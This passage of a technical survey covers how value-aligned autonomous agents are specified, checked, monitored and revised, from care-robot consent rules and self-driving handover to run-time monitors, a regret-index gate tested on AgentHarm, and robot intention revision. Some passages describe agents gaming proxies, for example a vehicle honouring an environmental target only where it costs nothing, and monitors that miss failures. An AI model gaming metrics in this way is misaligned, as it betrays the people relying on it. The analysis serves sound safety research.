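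The tool labels the conflict as situational and prints the two rules. Engineers can trace the rules back to the tasks, and the tasks to the goals of adjusting consent and monitoring vital signs. Such reports used to contain a lot of irrelevant detail. In a small evaluation in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a newer version filtered out more than 80% of the measure values as irrelevant to the conflict, and all participants resolved conflicts faster with it.

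The checker can't determine which rule to drop, since deleting either one would remove the contradiction. Silva Junior and colleagues discussed the question with two requirements experts and the engineer of the sensor system. The engineer explained that switching off the physical sensors would compromise the system, so the group ruled that out. They agreed that after switching to partial tracking, the system would anonymise the data and change how it transmits them. They then removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

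The revised system would therefore still collect data outdoors from a patient who had asked it not to. Anonymising the data may protect her privacy, but the normative goal was about her autonomy. She had no say in the session, and neither did a lawyer, although the goal's sources include data-protection regulations. Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish non-negotiable "hard" ethical constraints, such as safety, from "soft" values that allow trade-offs, such as privacy and autonomy. A patient might well classify these values differently. The method does at least record what the group gave up, so she or a regulator could challenge it.

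### Handing a conflict to the driver

A design team can't settle every conflict between values in advance. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes that self-driving vehicles should detect these conflicts on the road, resolve those that fall within agreed limits, and pass the rest on. The paper treats values as goals. A vehicle is in conflict when, given its beliefs, no available strategy is clearly better than the others at meeting its goals.

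Engineers already define an operational design domain for such vehicles, which covers conditions such as road type and weather. Rakow and colleagues add a value-aligned version, which states which goals the vehicle may sacrifice for which others and when it must hand over control. In their highway example, the vehicle may trade off lower emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow as it sees fit, because nobody has ranked these three goals. The other conditions are:

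| Condition | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | The vehicle doesn't plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds |
| Must stay true | It is on the highway in normal traffic, is heading for the agreed destination, and doesn't plan to leave within 30 seconds |
| Exit 1 | It is 85% confident that the journey will take over 20% longer, the limit set by the driver, and asks the driver what to do |
| Exit 2 | It is 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, and hands over control |

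This approach uses a partial order, whereas the body-sensor team had to choose which value took priority. The driver only has to say how much delay is too much, not how many grams of carbon dioxide a minute is worth.

Handing a decision over to the driver takes time. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a plain-language account by the same researchers, opens with a dog running into the road. The car can swerve towards an oncoming car, hit the barrier or hit the dog, and it has only a fraction of a second to choose, which is too short for any driver to take over. In the proposed design, the vehicle estimates the last moment at which an answer from the driver would still be useful and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case there is none. In the dog example, the fallback is in effect the decision, so the designers have to make it beforehand.

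### Settling requirements by argument

Like the body-sensor session, *ArgRE* deals with conflicts at the design stage, but software agents do the negotiating. Each agent is a language model told to argue for one concern, such as safety or efficiency. The system treats every proposal, critique and refinement as an argument, and records which arguments attack which. It accepts an argument if accepted arguments defend it, meaning that they attack all of its attackers. The most cautious set of accepted arguments, called the grounded extension, starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and adds whatever these defend.

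The worked example concerns how long a self-driving car may take to combine and verify its sensor data.

| Argument | From | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | Safety | Allow 500 milliseconds | None |
| a₂ | Efficiency | The planning cycle allows only 30 | a₁ |
| a₃ | Safety | Use a 30 ms check for most cases and a 500 ms check for anomalies | a₁, a₂ |
| a₄ | Efficiency | Run the slow check in the background and add a fallback | a₃ |
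| a₅ | Safety | Adopt a design that meets these conditions | a₃, a₄ |
| a₆ | Efficiency | Agreed | a₂ |

Nothing attacks a₅ or a₆, so the system accepts both. Together they defeat a₂, a₃ and a₄. But a₂ and a₃ were the only attackers of a₁, the original 500-millisecond proposal, so a₁ is accepted again even though the negotiation had replaced it. The formal rules give a clear reason for each acceptance, but the accepted set doesn't quite match what the parties agreed, and a later step has to merge a₁ into a₅.

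If two arguments attack each other and nothing else decides between them, the grounded extension contains neither. In one such case, a fast check conflicted with a limit on power use. The cautious setting left both out and flagged the gap for a person to review, while a more permissive setting kept the fast check because someone had ranked safety and efficiency above energy saving.

Three raters gave the system an average of 4.32 out of 5 for how well it justified its requirements, against 3.07 for a version without formal argumentation. The raters agreed only weakly. They also saw an argument graph for the full system but only a list of requirements for the other version, so a higher score for justification was to be expected. The full system satisfied 84.7% of the applicable regulatory clauses, compared with 98.2% for the version without argumentation.

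### Proving that an agent program keeps its rules

A consistent set of rules doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will follow them. Engineers can test this by model checking, in which a program examines every state that a model of the agent can reach. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, apply it to an extension of the GOAL language. The designer supplies:

- each agent's initial beliefs and goals
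- rules for choosing actions, exchanging messages and handling events
- the effects of each action, and optionally its probability of success
- the safety requirements

From the initial state, the software works out every state that the agents' possible actions could lead to, then does the same from each of those, until it has covered every possible execution. It passes the result to an existing model checker, which tests formulas such as

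AG safety

"A" means "on every path" and "G" means "in every state along that path", so the formula is true only if no sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state. A second checker handles probabilities.

In Yang and Holvoet's example, three warehouse robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station. The safety requirements are that each robot's battery stays at an acceptable level and that no robot ends up at a location marked unsafe. Yang and Holvoet also check that at least one error-free path leads to a state in which the robots have met all their goals. This proves that success is possible but doesn't guarantee it.

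None of these requirements expresses a human value, but a consent rule can take the same form:

AG ¬(TrackingOutdoors ∧ ¬ConsentOutdoors)

Checking a rule with a deadline requires a model that includes a clock. Calinescu and colleagues describe a tool that checks such rules, using the example that the home robot must call for help within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. In the faulty design, the robot is fetching ingredients when the person falls. The tool returns a sequence of events that breaks the rule: three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients, and two more before it calls. Engineers can use this sequence to see what to change.

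The number of states grows quickly with the number of deliveries. With one delivery per robot, the warehouse model had 1,799 states and the whole process took under two minutes. With three deliveries each, it had 45,743 states and took more than seven hours. Yang and Holvoet offer a shortcut that splits the larger problem into 11 smaller ones and takes about 25 minutes. If the shortcut finds an error, the program is faulty, but they don't prove that a program with no detected errors is sound.

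The generated model has been proved to match the agent program, but this doesn't show that the program matches the warehouse. The model's states consist of the robots' beliefs and goals, and the designer's list of action effects determines how the beliefs change. In that list, a move can succeed, end in a docking error or crash the system. If a robot could also stop in the wrong place while believing that it had arrived, the proof wouldn't cover that case. Likewise, a proof of the consent formula would show that the agent never tracks a patient outdoors when its stored setting forbids it, but it wouldn't protect her if the setting were out of date or the agent mistook outdoors for indoors.

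### When the proxy holds and the value doesn't

Even an agent with perfect sensors could follow every rule and still fail the person it serves, because the rules refer only to a proxy for the value. The first version of the home robot's emergency rule included an exception that delayed the call for help by four minutes if the person on the floor did not assent. Assent was the proxy for autonomy. But an unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would have followed the rule and delayed help for someone who urgently needed an ambulance.

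Calinescu and colleagues show that a checker can catch this mistake if the engineers also state what the robot is for. If its stated purpose is to call for help when a person is unresponsive, the tool reports that the rules are over-restrictive because they never allow the call. The engineers then limit the exception to people who respond, so the robot must be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise an answer.

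A second repair is more troubling. The four-minute ban could also stop the robot from calling for help after a smoke alarm, so the engineers cut it to one minute, which removes the conflict with the fire rule. But read literally, the new rule lets the robot call for help against a fully conscious person's wishes after one minute, even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would have protected her refusal better. The checker cannot rank that solution higher, because it compares rules only with other rules and with stated purposes, and autonomy itself cannot be given to it for comparison.

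Consent settings have similar weaknesses. A patient may agree to full tracking because she fears worse care if she refuses, or she may forget what she agreed to. The condition that she knows the purpose and protocol may record only that somebody told her about them. Calinescu and colleagues note that consent is a continuing process and may need renewal over days or weeks.

Experts can disagree about which value a consent rule protects. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, asked four researchers to review rules for a rehabilitation robot. One rule stopped the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two of the researchers thought it protected autonomy, while a third considered it a legal requirement that did nothing to promote autonomy. The team adopted the third researcher's view. The distinction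 matters when someone revises the rule, because a signed form may satisfy the law without giving the patient any real control.

An agent can also easily satisfy a proxy that counts how often it honours a value, by honouring the value only when doing so is easy. Rakow and colleagues suggest, as one possible pattern, that a vehicle might put the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance it travels. A vehicle could meet this target on stretches where saving fuel doesn't slow it down, and ignore the environment wherever it mattered. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how often an agent may set a value aside before it counts as misaligned.

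A normative goal records the principle next to its proxy, which helps reviewers notice gaps between the two, but reviewers still have to check for them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into classical logic for use on robots, calls an ethical review of the whole system essential.

### How little of this has reached real use

De Sanctis and colleagues ran the most extensive test of SLEEC rules covered here, using software they built to apply the rules while a robot runs. In 750 simulated cases with random conditions, the software always selected the response the rules prescribed, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. This shows that it applies the rules correctly and quickly, but not that the rules are good, because the rules themselves defined the right answers. The team also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, which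 guided a user through exercises. That rule includes a one-minute rest, but the prototype could not yet handle time limits.

The other work is at an earlier stage. The body-sensor study consists of one case and one negotiation session, and nobody has yet built the design proposed for road vehicles. Yang and Holvoet modelled a real logistics system, but their published results cover checking the program, not how the robots performed afterwards. None of these studies followed patients, drivers or other users living with such an agent, so there is no evidence yet that people find agents more respectful of their values when engineers have turned those values into rules.

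## How a running agent's goals are monitored

A proof that an agent program follows its rules doesn't cover events missing from the designer's model. Engineers therefore also attach monitors, which check during operation whether a goal or an assumption still holds. Unlike a model checker, a monitor examines only the current run, so it gives no assurance about others. But it needs no model of the agent, so it also works on systems whose internal workings nobody can inspect.

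### From a formula to a verdict

Engineers can generate a monitor from a goal's formula instead of programming it by hand. The difficulty is that temporal formulas describe whole histories, including the future, while a monitor has only the events so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), deal with this by allowing three verdicts:

- **True:** every possible continuation of the run satisfies the formula.
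- **False:** no possible continuation satisfies it.
- **Inconclusive:** some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

Suppose a robot must not move until it has loaded its map. A monitor checking this rule gives a permanent verdict of "false" if the robot moves first, or "true" if the map loads first. Until one of these happens, the verdict is "inconclusive". A monitor limited to "true" and "false" would have to return one of them too early.

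To build the monitor, a program translates the formula and its negation into two automata, simple machines that change state with each new event. For each state, the program determines whether the run could still satisfy the formula and whether it could still violate it. The monitor returns false once the run can no longer satisfy the formula, and true once the run can no longer violate it. It therefore reports a failure at the first event that makes failure unavoidable. Monitors for long formulas can in theory become enormous, but Bauer and colleagues found that almost all the monitors for a standard collection of specifications had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

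The definition is awkward for Achieve goals, because without a deadline their verdict can never become false. One such goal is that after somebody reports an incident, an ambulance will eventually be at the scene. After an hour or even a year without an ambulance, the verdict is still inconclusive, because one might yet arrive. With a 14-minute deadline, the verdict becomes false if no ambulance has arrived when the 14 minutes are up.

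| Goal, for a single incident or trip | Can a monitor see it succeed? | Can a monitor see it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve, no deadline | Yes | No |
| Achieve, with a deadline | Yes | Yes |
| Maintain, with no end | No | Yes |
| Maintain until the trip ends | Yes | Yes |

A standing goal also covers every future incident, so even with a deadline a monitor can never confirm that it has been met. Engineers therefore count successes and failures case by case. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer and colleagues split the inconclusive verdict into "possibly violated" and "possibly satisfied". An ambulance that hasn't arrived would count as a possible violation. This warning is useful but doesn't distinguish a slow ambulance from a lost one.

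A monitor also needs a way to detect the events in the formula. Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues' *RELAX* (2009) presents a language in which engineers write down which facts about the environment matter, what the sensors can measure, and how to infer the facts from the measurements. In its case study, an automated home has to make sure that its resident, Mary, drinks enough. No sensor measures this directly. Some of her cups measure how much liquid they hold and others detect spills, so the home estimates her intake from what leaves the cup. The estimate is too high when Mary waters her flowers from a cup. Sensors in the taps and the toilet can help correct it, but someone has to anticipate this use of the water first.

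### Deciding how much failure to accept

The idea of comparing requirements with run-time behaviour goes back at least to 1998, when Feather, Fickas, van Lamsweerde and Ponsard published a paper on reconciling the two. They proposed anticipating some deviations in the specification and resolving unpredicted ones while the system runs. But a single deviation doesn't always call for action, so later researchers looked for ways to specify how much failure is acceptable.

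Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues (2010), in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, do this with requirements about other requirements. Their examples for an ambulance dispatch system include these:

- Entering the emergency information should never fail.
- The assumption that communication networks are working should hold 99% of the time.
- Ambulances should arrive within 10 minutes in 60% of cases and within 15 minutes in 80%, measured daily.
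- Searches of the call database should succeed 95% of the time over each week, and this weekly target should itself have a 75% success rate over each month.

Because the assumption about networks has its own monitor, engineers can tell whether the software or its surroundings caused a failure. In a later version of the paper, Souza and colleagues add a requirement that the system decide within five minutes whether a call duplicates an earlier one. The deadline applies whether the answer is yes or no.

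Whittle and colleagues express tolerance for deviations from a requirement in words instead of percentages. Engineers first separate requirements that must always hold from those that the system may relax under pressure. For example, an office system required to synchronise a user's devices every 30 minutes could instead be required to do so "as close as possible to" every 30 minutes. They define the phrase in fuzzy logic, which gives statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In their example of "roughly two", the number 2 has degree 1, and the degree falls steadily to 0 at 1.5 and 2.5, so 2.25 has degree 0.5.

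This flexibility can make a requirement impossible to violate. Whittle and colleagues describe Mary's minimum liquid intake as life-critical, but their relaxed version requires the home to get as close as possible to the minimum and to reach it "eventually". Falling short only lowers the degree to which the first part is true, and the second part has no deadline. A monitor could report that Mary is drinking too little today, but never that the home had violated the requirement. To make violations detectable, engineers would have to add a time limit or a lowest acceptable degree.

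### Measuring obstacles while the system runs

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals* (2017), turn their method for estimating obstacles into one for measuring them. Before a system is built, engineers rely on experts' guesses about how often an ambulance will get stuck in traffic. Once it is running, it can count. Their design uses a loop that is common in software that adapts itself:

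1. **Monitor.** The system measures how often each obstacle occurs.
2. **Analyse.** It calculates how often the high-level goals succeed and compares this with the required rates.
3. **Plan.** If a goal falls short, it selects countermeasures from a list that engineers have prepared.
4. **Execute.** It switches on the software for the new countermeasures and switches off whatever they replace.

Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, explains the first step with a system that measures a river and warns residents of floods. One obstacle is dust that lasts for two seconds, which means three dusty readings in a row at one reading per second. The system starts a new check for this obstacle at every reading. Suppose the readings are dusty, dusty, dusty, clear. The first check ends as true at the third reading. The second and third checks end as false at the fourth reading because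 the air clears too soon, and the fourth check is false at once. The rate of true checks is one in three for those that began in dust and zero for the one that began in clear air. The system takes the higher rate, 33%, as its estimate for the obstacle.

The analysis combines these rates. If dust spoils 5% of depth readings and false echoes independently spoil 2%, the share of bad readings is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069

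and 93.1% are accurate. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's printed example sets the required rate at 92% and concludes that the system has to adapt. This must be a slip, since 93.1% is good enough.

Reliable rates take time to collect. Cailliau calculates the number of observations needed to estimate a rate of about 20% to within one percentage point, with 95% certainty:

n = (1.96 / 0.01)² × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 6,146

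At one observation per second, collecting that many takes an hour and 42 minutes. The real figure is probably higher, because the formula assumes independent observations, and checks a second apart share most of their readings. After thousands of observations, a sudden change hardly moves the average, so Cailliau suggests keeping only recent checks, for example the last 100. By the same formula, 100 checks leave a margin of about eight points either way, so designers have to decide how much precision to give up for a faster response.

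### Choosing a countermeasure

Each countermeasure has a cost. The system looks for the lowest-cost combination that raises the high-level goals to their required rates and contains no conflicting countermeasures. If several combinations cost the same, it chooses the one with the highest success rate.

In the flood example, the system warns residents of imminent danger in only 52% of cases, below the required 80%. Measuring the river's speed with a camera instead of ultrasound raises this to 58%. Eight combinations of measures reach at least 80%, at costs between 2 and 4, and the best one with a cost of 2 reaches 81%. Another combination has a cost of 4 but reaches only 77%, so adding measures doesn't always help. If none of the options is good enough, the system can ask a person to step in.

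Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tested the method on a simulation of Brussels with 15 ambulances and 100 incidents over four hours. The tool ran monitors for 158 obstacles, evaluated 351 facts every second and checked every five minutes whether the goals met their required rates. In each of three scenarios, the success rate fell below its threshold and recovered after the system adapted. Surprising results also helped the researchers find mistakes in their own specifications, such as missing conditions and unrealistic time limits.

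In the rush-hour scenario, the system selected two countermeasures when traffic jams became more frequent. One sent another ambulance if the first got stuck. The other only relaxed the goal, allowing more time for the drive to hospital without changing any software. The published graph shows the success rate rising back above its threshold, but it doesn't show how much of this improvement patients would have noticed.

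When a requirement changes, its monitor has to change too. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (2023) describes monitors that engineers can update without losing the results gathered so far. In tests that included a prototype body-sensor network, updating the monitors was more than five times faster than restarting them.

### A regret index for handing over control

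Monitors of this kind need working sensors and plenty of data. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, propose a gate that relies mainly on the log of an agent's dealings with its user. The gate determines whether the agent carries on, stops to reconsider or hands over to a person. One of its inputs is surprise, a yes-or-no flag for observations that the goal model didn't anticipate. The other is regret, which they define as the comparison between the action taken and a better one that was available. They measure regret with an index built from three quantities:

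- **Persistence**, P = 0.1 · e^(0.15n), where n is the number of prompts the agent has recently given.
- **Sensitivity**, S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A. L is the user's response time divided by the expected time, R is the rate of refusals, and A is the rate at which the user abandons tasks.
- **Trust buffer**, T, which starts at 1. After each action, the agent multiplies it by (1 − 0.05 × index), down to a minimum of 0.05.

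The index is P × S / T, with a maximum of 1. The table shows the rules with the default threshold of 0.6 and the critical threshold of 0.8 that Almohammadi and colleagues use in some of their simulations.

| Index | Surprise? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | No | Carries on |
| Below 0.6 | Yes | Slows down, gathers more information or notifies somebody |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Either | Interrupts its task or switches to a fail-safe mode |
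| 0.8 or more | Either | Hands over to a person or an emergency service |

A high index takes effect with or without surprise, so a frozen sensor can't disable the gate.

In the paper's example, an agent prompts an elderly resident to take medication. The resident needs 15 seconds to respond instead of the expected 5, so L is 3. With R at 0.2 and A at 0.1, S is 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with T at 0.8, the index is 0.135 × 1.58 / 0.8, or about 0.27, and the agent continues. After five prompts, with T at 0.6, it is 0.212 × 1.58 / 0.6, or about 0.56, just below the threshold for reconsidering.

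These results depend heavily on figures that somebody chose. The trust values of 0.8 and 0.6 don't follow from the update rule. Under that rule, a buffer that started at 1 would still be at about 0.95 after five such prompts, giving an index of about 0.35. For life-critical uses, Almohammadi and colleagues recommend 0.25 instead of 0.15 in the exponent. Changing only that number in their example gives an index of 0.92 after five prompts, and the agent calls for help.

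The paper's main test consisted of 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each. The user resisted the agent with 70% probability at each step, and a surprise occurred with 20% probability. The paper also simulated frozen sensors that reported no surprises. The full gate prevented silent failure in every run, while a version that responded only to surprise failed silently in 96% of runs and a version with a fixed trust buffer in 34%. The full gate first intervened after 4.1 steps on average, compared with 72 for the surprise-only version. Raising the threshold for reconsidering to 0.8 made the gate break two of its five formal safety properties in nearly every run, so the paper advises a threshold of at most 0.7.

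The comparison with the surprise-only version is rather one-sided, because a gate that responds only to surprise can't work when the sensors report none. A bigger problem is that the simulation has no separate record of whether the user was in danger. The full gate detected "risk" 17.5 times faster, but "risk" here meant that the gate's own index had crossed a threshold. It also had no false alarms, but Almohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that they defined false alarms by the threshold and not by whether the user was actually safe.

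They then tested the gate on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which people ask agents to do harmful things with tools, such as posting a synthetic video as authentic footage. They applied it to existing records of how seven models had handled 208 scenarios. With the gate, the share of harmful tasks that were stopped rose from 84.1% to 90.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. The other five models had refused fewer than 7% of the tasks, and their results changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The paper concludes that the gate can strengthen a model's safety training but can't replace it.

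Another possible explanation is the test setup. According to the paper's results table, the two models that improved were the only ones tested with simulated tools. The other five received the scenarios as plain chat and were counted as refusing if their replies contained phrases such as "I cannot". The index grows with each tool call, so there is little for it to measure in a chat reply. All the scenarios were also harmful, so the test doesn't show how much legitimate work the gate would block.

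### Danger or annoyance?

In the AgentHarm test, Almohammadi and colleagues changed L from a response time to a weight for the severity of the harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright violations. The index tracked danger in this test because the researchers had set these weights by hand. By their formulas, with no refusals or abandoned tasks, a cybercrime scenario crosses 0.6 at the second tool call and a copyright scenario at the seventh.

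In ordinary use, every input to the index describes friction between the agent and its user. The paper opens with a medical agent that mistakes a harmless heart irregularity for cardiac arrest and gives the patient a high-voltage shock. If the agent had given no prompts and the patient had been responding at normal speed, the index just before the shock would have been 0.1 × 0.5 / 1, or 0.05. But a resident who has already taken the medication and is tired of being asked could raise the index enough to summon an ambulance. The formula also doesn't compare the agent's action with any alternative, although the paper defines regret by that comparison.

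So the index mostly measures annoyance. Annoyance is still some evidence of danger, since a person who ignores five prompts may have fallen, and the log of prompts keeps working when a motion sensor breaks. A high index could justify sending a caregiver to check on the person, but a low index is weak evidence that an action is safe. Nobody has yet compared the index with data from real users.

### What monitors miss

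When a sensor breaks, the system it monitors often appears to be working well. In one of the Brussels scenarios, ambulance crews working late at night forgot to press the buttons that report their status. A monitor needs a second source, such as the vehicle's location, to distinguish a forgotten button press from an ambulance that hasn't arrived. Engineers can also require every sensor to report at regular intervals. The flood system, for example, requires a speed reading every five seconds. This reveals a sensor that has stopped reporting, but not one that keeps sending its last reading.

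Monitors can also raise false alarms. In Cailliau's flood simulation, noisy camera images pushed a goal below its required rate for two seconds, too briefly to trigger an adaptation. Larger systems have more chances for false alarms. If each of 158 monitors gave one on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, operators would see at least one on about 80% of days. They would probably start to ignore the alarms. Stricter thresholds would reduce the number of false alarms, but the monitors would miss more real failures.

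Better thresholds don't help with effects that no goal mentions. Cailliau's method takes its list of facts to observe from the formulas for the obstacles, so it misses the same effects that obstacle analysis misses, and a box-moving robot that dirties the rug can still get a perfect record. Almohammadi and colleagues' surprise flag is meant to catch what the goal model left out, but engineers set its margins for particular pairs of goals and obstacles. It would therefore miss the dirty rug unless someone had already written a goal about the rug.

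## How and by whom goals are revised

When a monitor shows that a goal is failing, somebody or something still has to decide what to change. The Brussels simulation has two responses to traffic jams. Sending a second ambulance is a new way to meet the same goal, while allowing more time for the drive makes the goal easier to meet. Both raise the measured success rate, so a user can't tell from the rate alone which change was made.

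### Three kinds of change

An agent may need a new plan, a new goal, or an update on what its user wants. The table shows each case for the box-moving robot.

| What changes | Example | Evidence that justifies it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | A chair blocks route C, so the robot takes route B | The old plan no longer works, or another is clearly better | The robot, within limits already set |
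| The goal | Every route is blocked, so the robot leaves the box in the hallway | Nobody can meet the goal as stated, or it fails under every plan tried | Whoever set the goal |
| What the user wants | The owner would now rather keep the box where it is | The owner's word | The owner |

The robot may need permission even to change its plan, since route B involves moving a vase. Sensors can show that a route is blocked, but not that the owner has changed her mind. If she carries the box back to where it started, she may want it there or may only be sweeping the floor, so the robot has to ask.

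### When to reconsider

*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary household robot called Bobby. Its owner sends it out for beer, the owner's partner meets it on the way and sends it home to clean, and a friend then asks it to clear snow off a car. Bobby drops each task for the next and finishes none of them. After a software update, it puts off every task until the last moment, so when an open bridge delays it, the shop is closed by the time it arrives. A third version keeps a schedule but can't rearrange it. When asked at noon to clean the house, it cleans for three hours and misses the shopping trip planned for two o'clock.

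In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how readily an agent should reconsider its plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and vanish and an agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time on deliberation that rarely changed what they did. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared.

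The time deliberation takes matters as well as the rate of change. Suppose, with invented figures, that the box-moving robot needs ten pushes and takes two seconds to reconsider. A cautious robot that reconsiders after every push spends 20 seconds doing so. A bold robot spends no time reconsidering, but loses 60 seconds whenever the route becomes blocked. The cautious robot is faster on average if the route becomes blocked on more than a third of trips. If reconsidering took four seconds, that threshold would be two-thirds.

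Ideally, an agent would deliberate only when doing so would change its decision, but it can't know this without deliberating. Designers can approximate the ideal with the kind of override that Bratman and colleagues proposed, which makes the agent reconsider when, for example, it meets an obstacle on its route or its owner gives a new instruction. The Tileworld experiments are less useful for studying new instructions, because the agent may switch from one hole to another, but its overall purpose of scoring points never changes, and the simulation includes no owner who could change it.

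### Keeping beliefs and intentions consistent

After reconsidering, an agent should have a set of intentions it could carry out. Logicians already had a theory of belief change, called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Roughly, the agent accepts the new information, stays consistent, and gives up as little as possible of its earlier beliefs. Several groups have since studied how intentions change, including van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge in 2007 and Icard, Pacuit and Shoham in 2010. According to *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016), most of this work starts from Cohen and Levesque's logic. Van Zee and colleagues, who include Icard and Pacuit, start instead from Shoham's idea that an agent keeps its beliefs and intentions in a database that a separate planner updates.

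In their system, an intention is a pair (a, t) of an action and the time at which the agent will do it. They also separate two kinds of belief. Strong beliefs don't depend on the agent's plans, and they include beliefs about which actions are possible. Weak beliefs follow from the agent's strong beliefs together with its intentions. If Bobby intends to buy food this morning, it weakly believes that there will be food in the house this afternoon.

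Treating an intention as just another belief, such as "I will buy food this morning", and applying AGM to it fails for two reasons. First, consistency is too weak a test. In an example from van Zee and colleagues, Bobby has enough money for food or for cleaning equipment, but not for both. The weak beliefs "I will buy food" and "I will buy equipment" are logically consistent, although Bobby can't act on both. Second, AGM lets new information displace old beliefs. If intentions could do the same, Bobby could make its plan consistent by ceasing to believe that it is short of money, which would be wishful thinking.

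To deal with the first problem, van Zee and colleagues require coherence. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2. The condition is then

◊₀ ⋁ₓ pre(food, x, equip)₀

Here pre(food, x, equip)₀ means that the preconditions hold for doing these three actions in order from time 0, ⋁ₓ means "for at least one action x", and ◊₀ means "it is possible at time 0". The database is coherent if Bobby's strong beliefs don't rule out this formula. Bobby doesn't have to believe that the preconditions hold. It can plan a dinner assuming that the guests are coming, and has to drop the plan only if it learns that they aren't.

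To prevent wishful thinking, they have the agent revise its strong beliefs first, without regard to its intentions. It then holds those beliefs fixed while it revises its intentions. If I is the old set of intentions, i the new one and I′ the result, five postulates apply:

- **P1:** I′ is coherent with the beliefs.
- **P2:** If i is coherent with the beliefs by itself, I′ includes it.
- **P3:** If i fits with everything in I, the agent keeps everything and adds i.
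- **P4:** I′ contains nothing except i and members of I.
- **P5:** The agent drops nothing unnecessarily, so adding back any dropped intentions would make the set incoherent.

Suppose Bobby intends to buy food and then cook, and is given a new intention to buy cleaning equipment. P2 requires Bobby to accept the new intention, so Bobby has to drop the intention to buy food. If there is no other way to get ingredients, Bobby also has to drop the intention to cook and the belief that there will be dinner.

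P5 doesn't always settle what to drop. If a new errand leaves time for only one of two older ones, dropping either satisfies the postulates. Van Zee and colleagues leave the choice to a "selection function", which represents the agent's preferences about what to keep. Their main theorem is that a revision procedure satisfies the postulates for beliefs and intentions exactly when it corresponds to a suitable ranking of possible situations together with such a function. The logic therefore ensures that the remaining intentions are jointly feasible as far as the agent knows, but not that the most important ones are kept.

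P4 also makes rescheduling awkward for the third version of Bobby. Every intention has a fixed time, so "shop at two" and "shop at three" are different intentions, and the robot can't change one into the other. It can only drop the two o'clock trip, and the planner then has to propose a later one.

A coherent plan can still be unacceptable. Van Zee and colleagues point out that an agent, Bobby, could coherently intend to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2 if it were able to rob a bank at time 1. If robbing the bank were the only way to do both, the database could even imply that Bobby will do it. Designers would have to exclude such actions separately.

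P2 gives the newest intention precedence even if the agent has to discard every other one, so a friend's request about a snowy car could displace everything the owner had asked for. Van Zee and colleagues assume that something else has checked whether the agent should accept the new intention before their postulates apply.

### From a surprise to a new goal

Not every new goal comes from an instruction. In goal reasoning, an agent forms goals of its own in response to events that it didn't expect. The process has four steps:

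1. **Detect a discrepancy.** After five pushes, the robot expects the box to be five squares along and the floor to be dry. Its camera shows the box in the right place with a wet trail behind it.
2. **Explain it.** The box may be leaking, or somebody may have just mopped the floor.
3. **Form a new goal.** If the box is leaking, the robot could adopt the goal of keeping the liquid off the rug.
4. **Rank it against the others.** The robot has to decide whether to protect the rug first or finish the delivery.

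The explanation for an unmet goal also determines which kind of change is justified. Suppose a robot has pushed a box and later finds it back at its starting point. If the box slid back because the floor slopes, the robot needs a new plan. If the owner carried it back, the robot should find out whether she still wants it moved. An agent that tries again without finding out why the box moved back would treat both cases as a failed push.

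Errors can enter at every step. If each of the four steps went right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would go right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The 90% is invented, but the example suggests why an agent should be able to report its explanation as well as its new goal. An owner who knows that somebody has just mopped the floor can then correct the robot's explanation before it acts.

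*Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) summarises one design close to this pattern, the Metacognitive Loop. It continuously monitors the agent's expectations, detects when events violate them, assesses the cause and guides the agent to a response. Costantini's own approach is lighter because it checks only the aspects of behaviour that the designer considers relevant, each at a chosen frequency. In one example, an agent checks every ten minutes during office hours that the temperature is between 19 and 21 degrees. If it isn't, the agent corrects it with whichever energy source is cheapest at the time.

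This saves computing time, but the thermostat agent changes only its plan, not its goals. Like other monitors, it would miss a burst pipe unless a designer had anticipated one, and events that require new goals are often unanticipated.

### Repairing a goal model from examples

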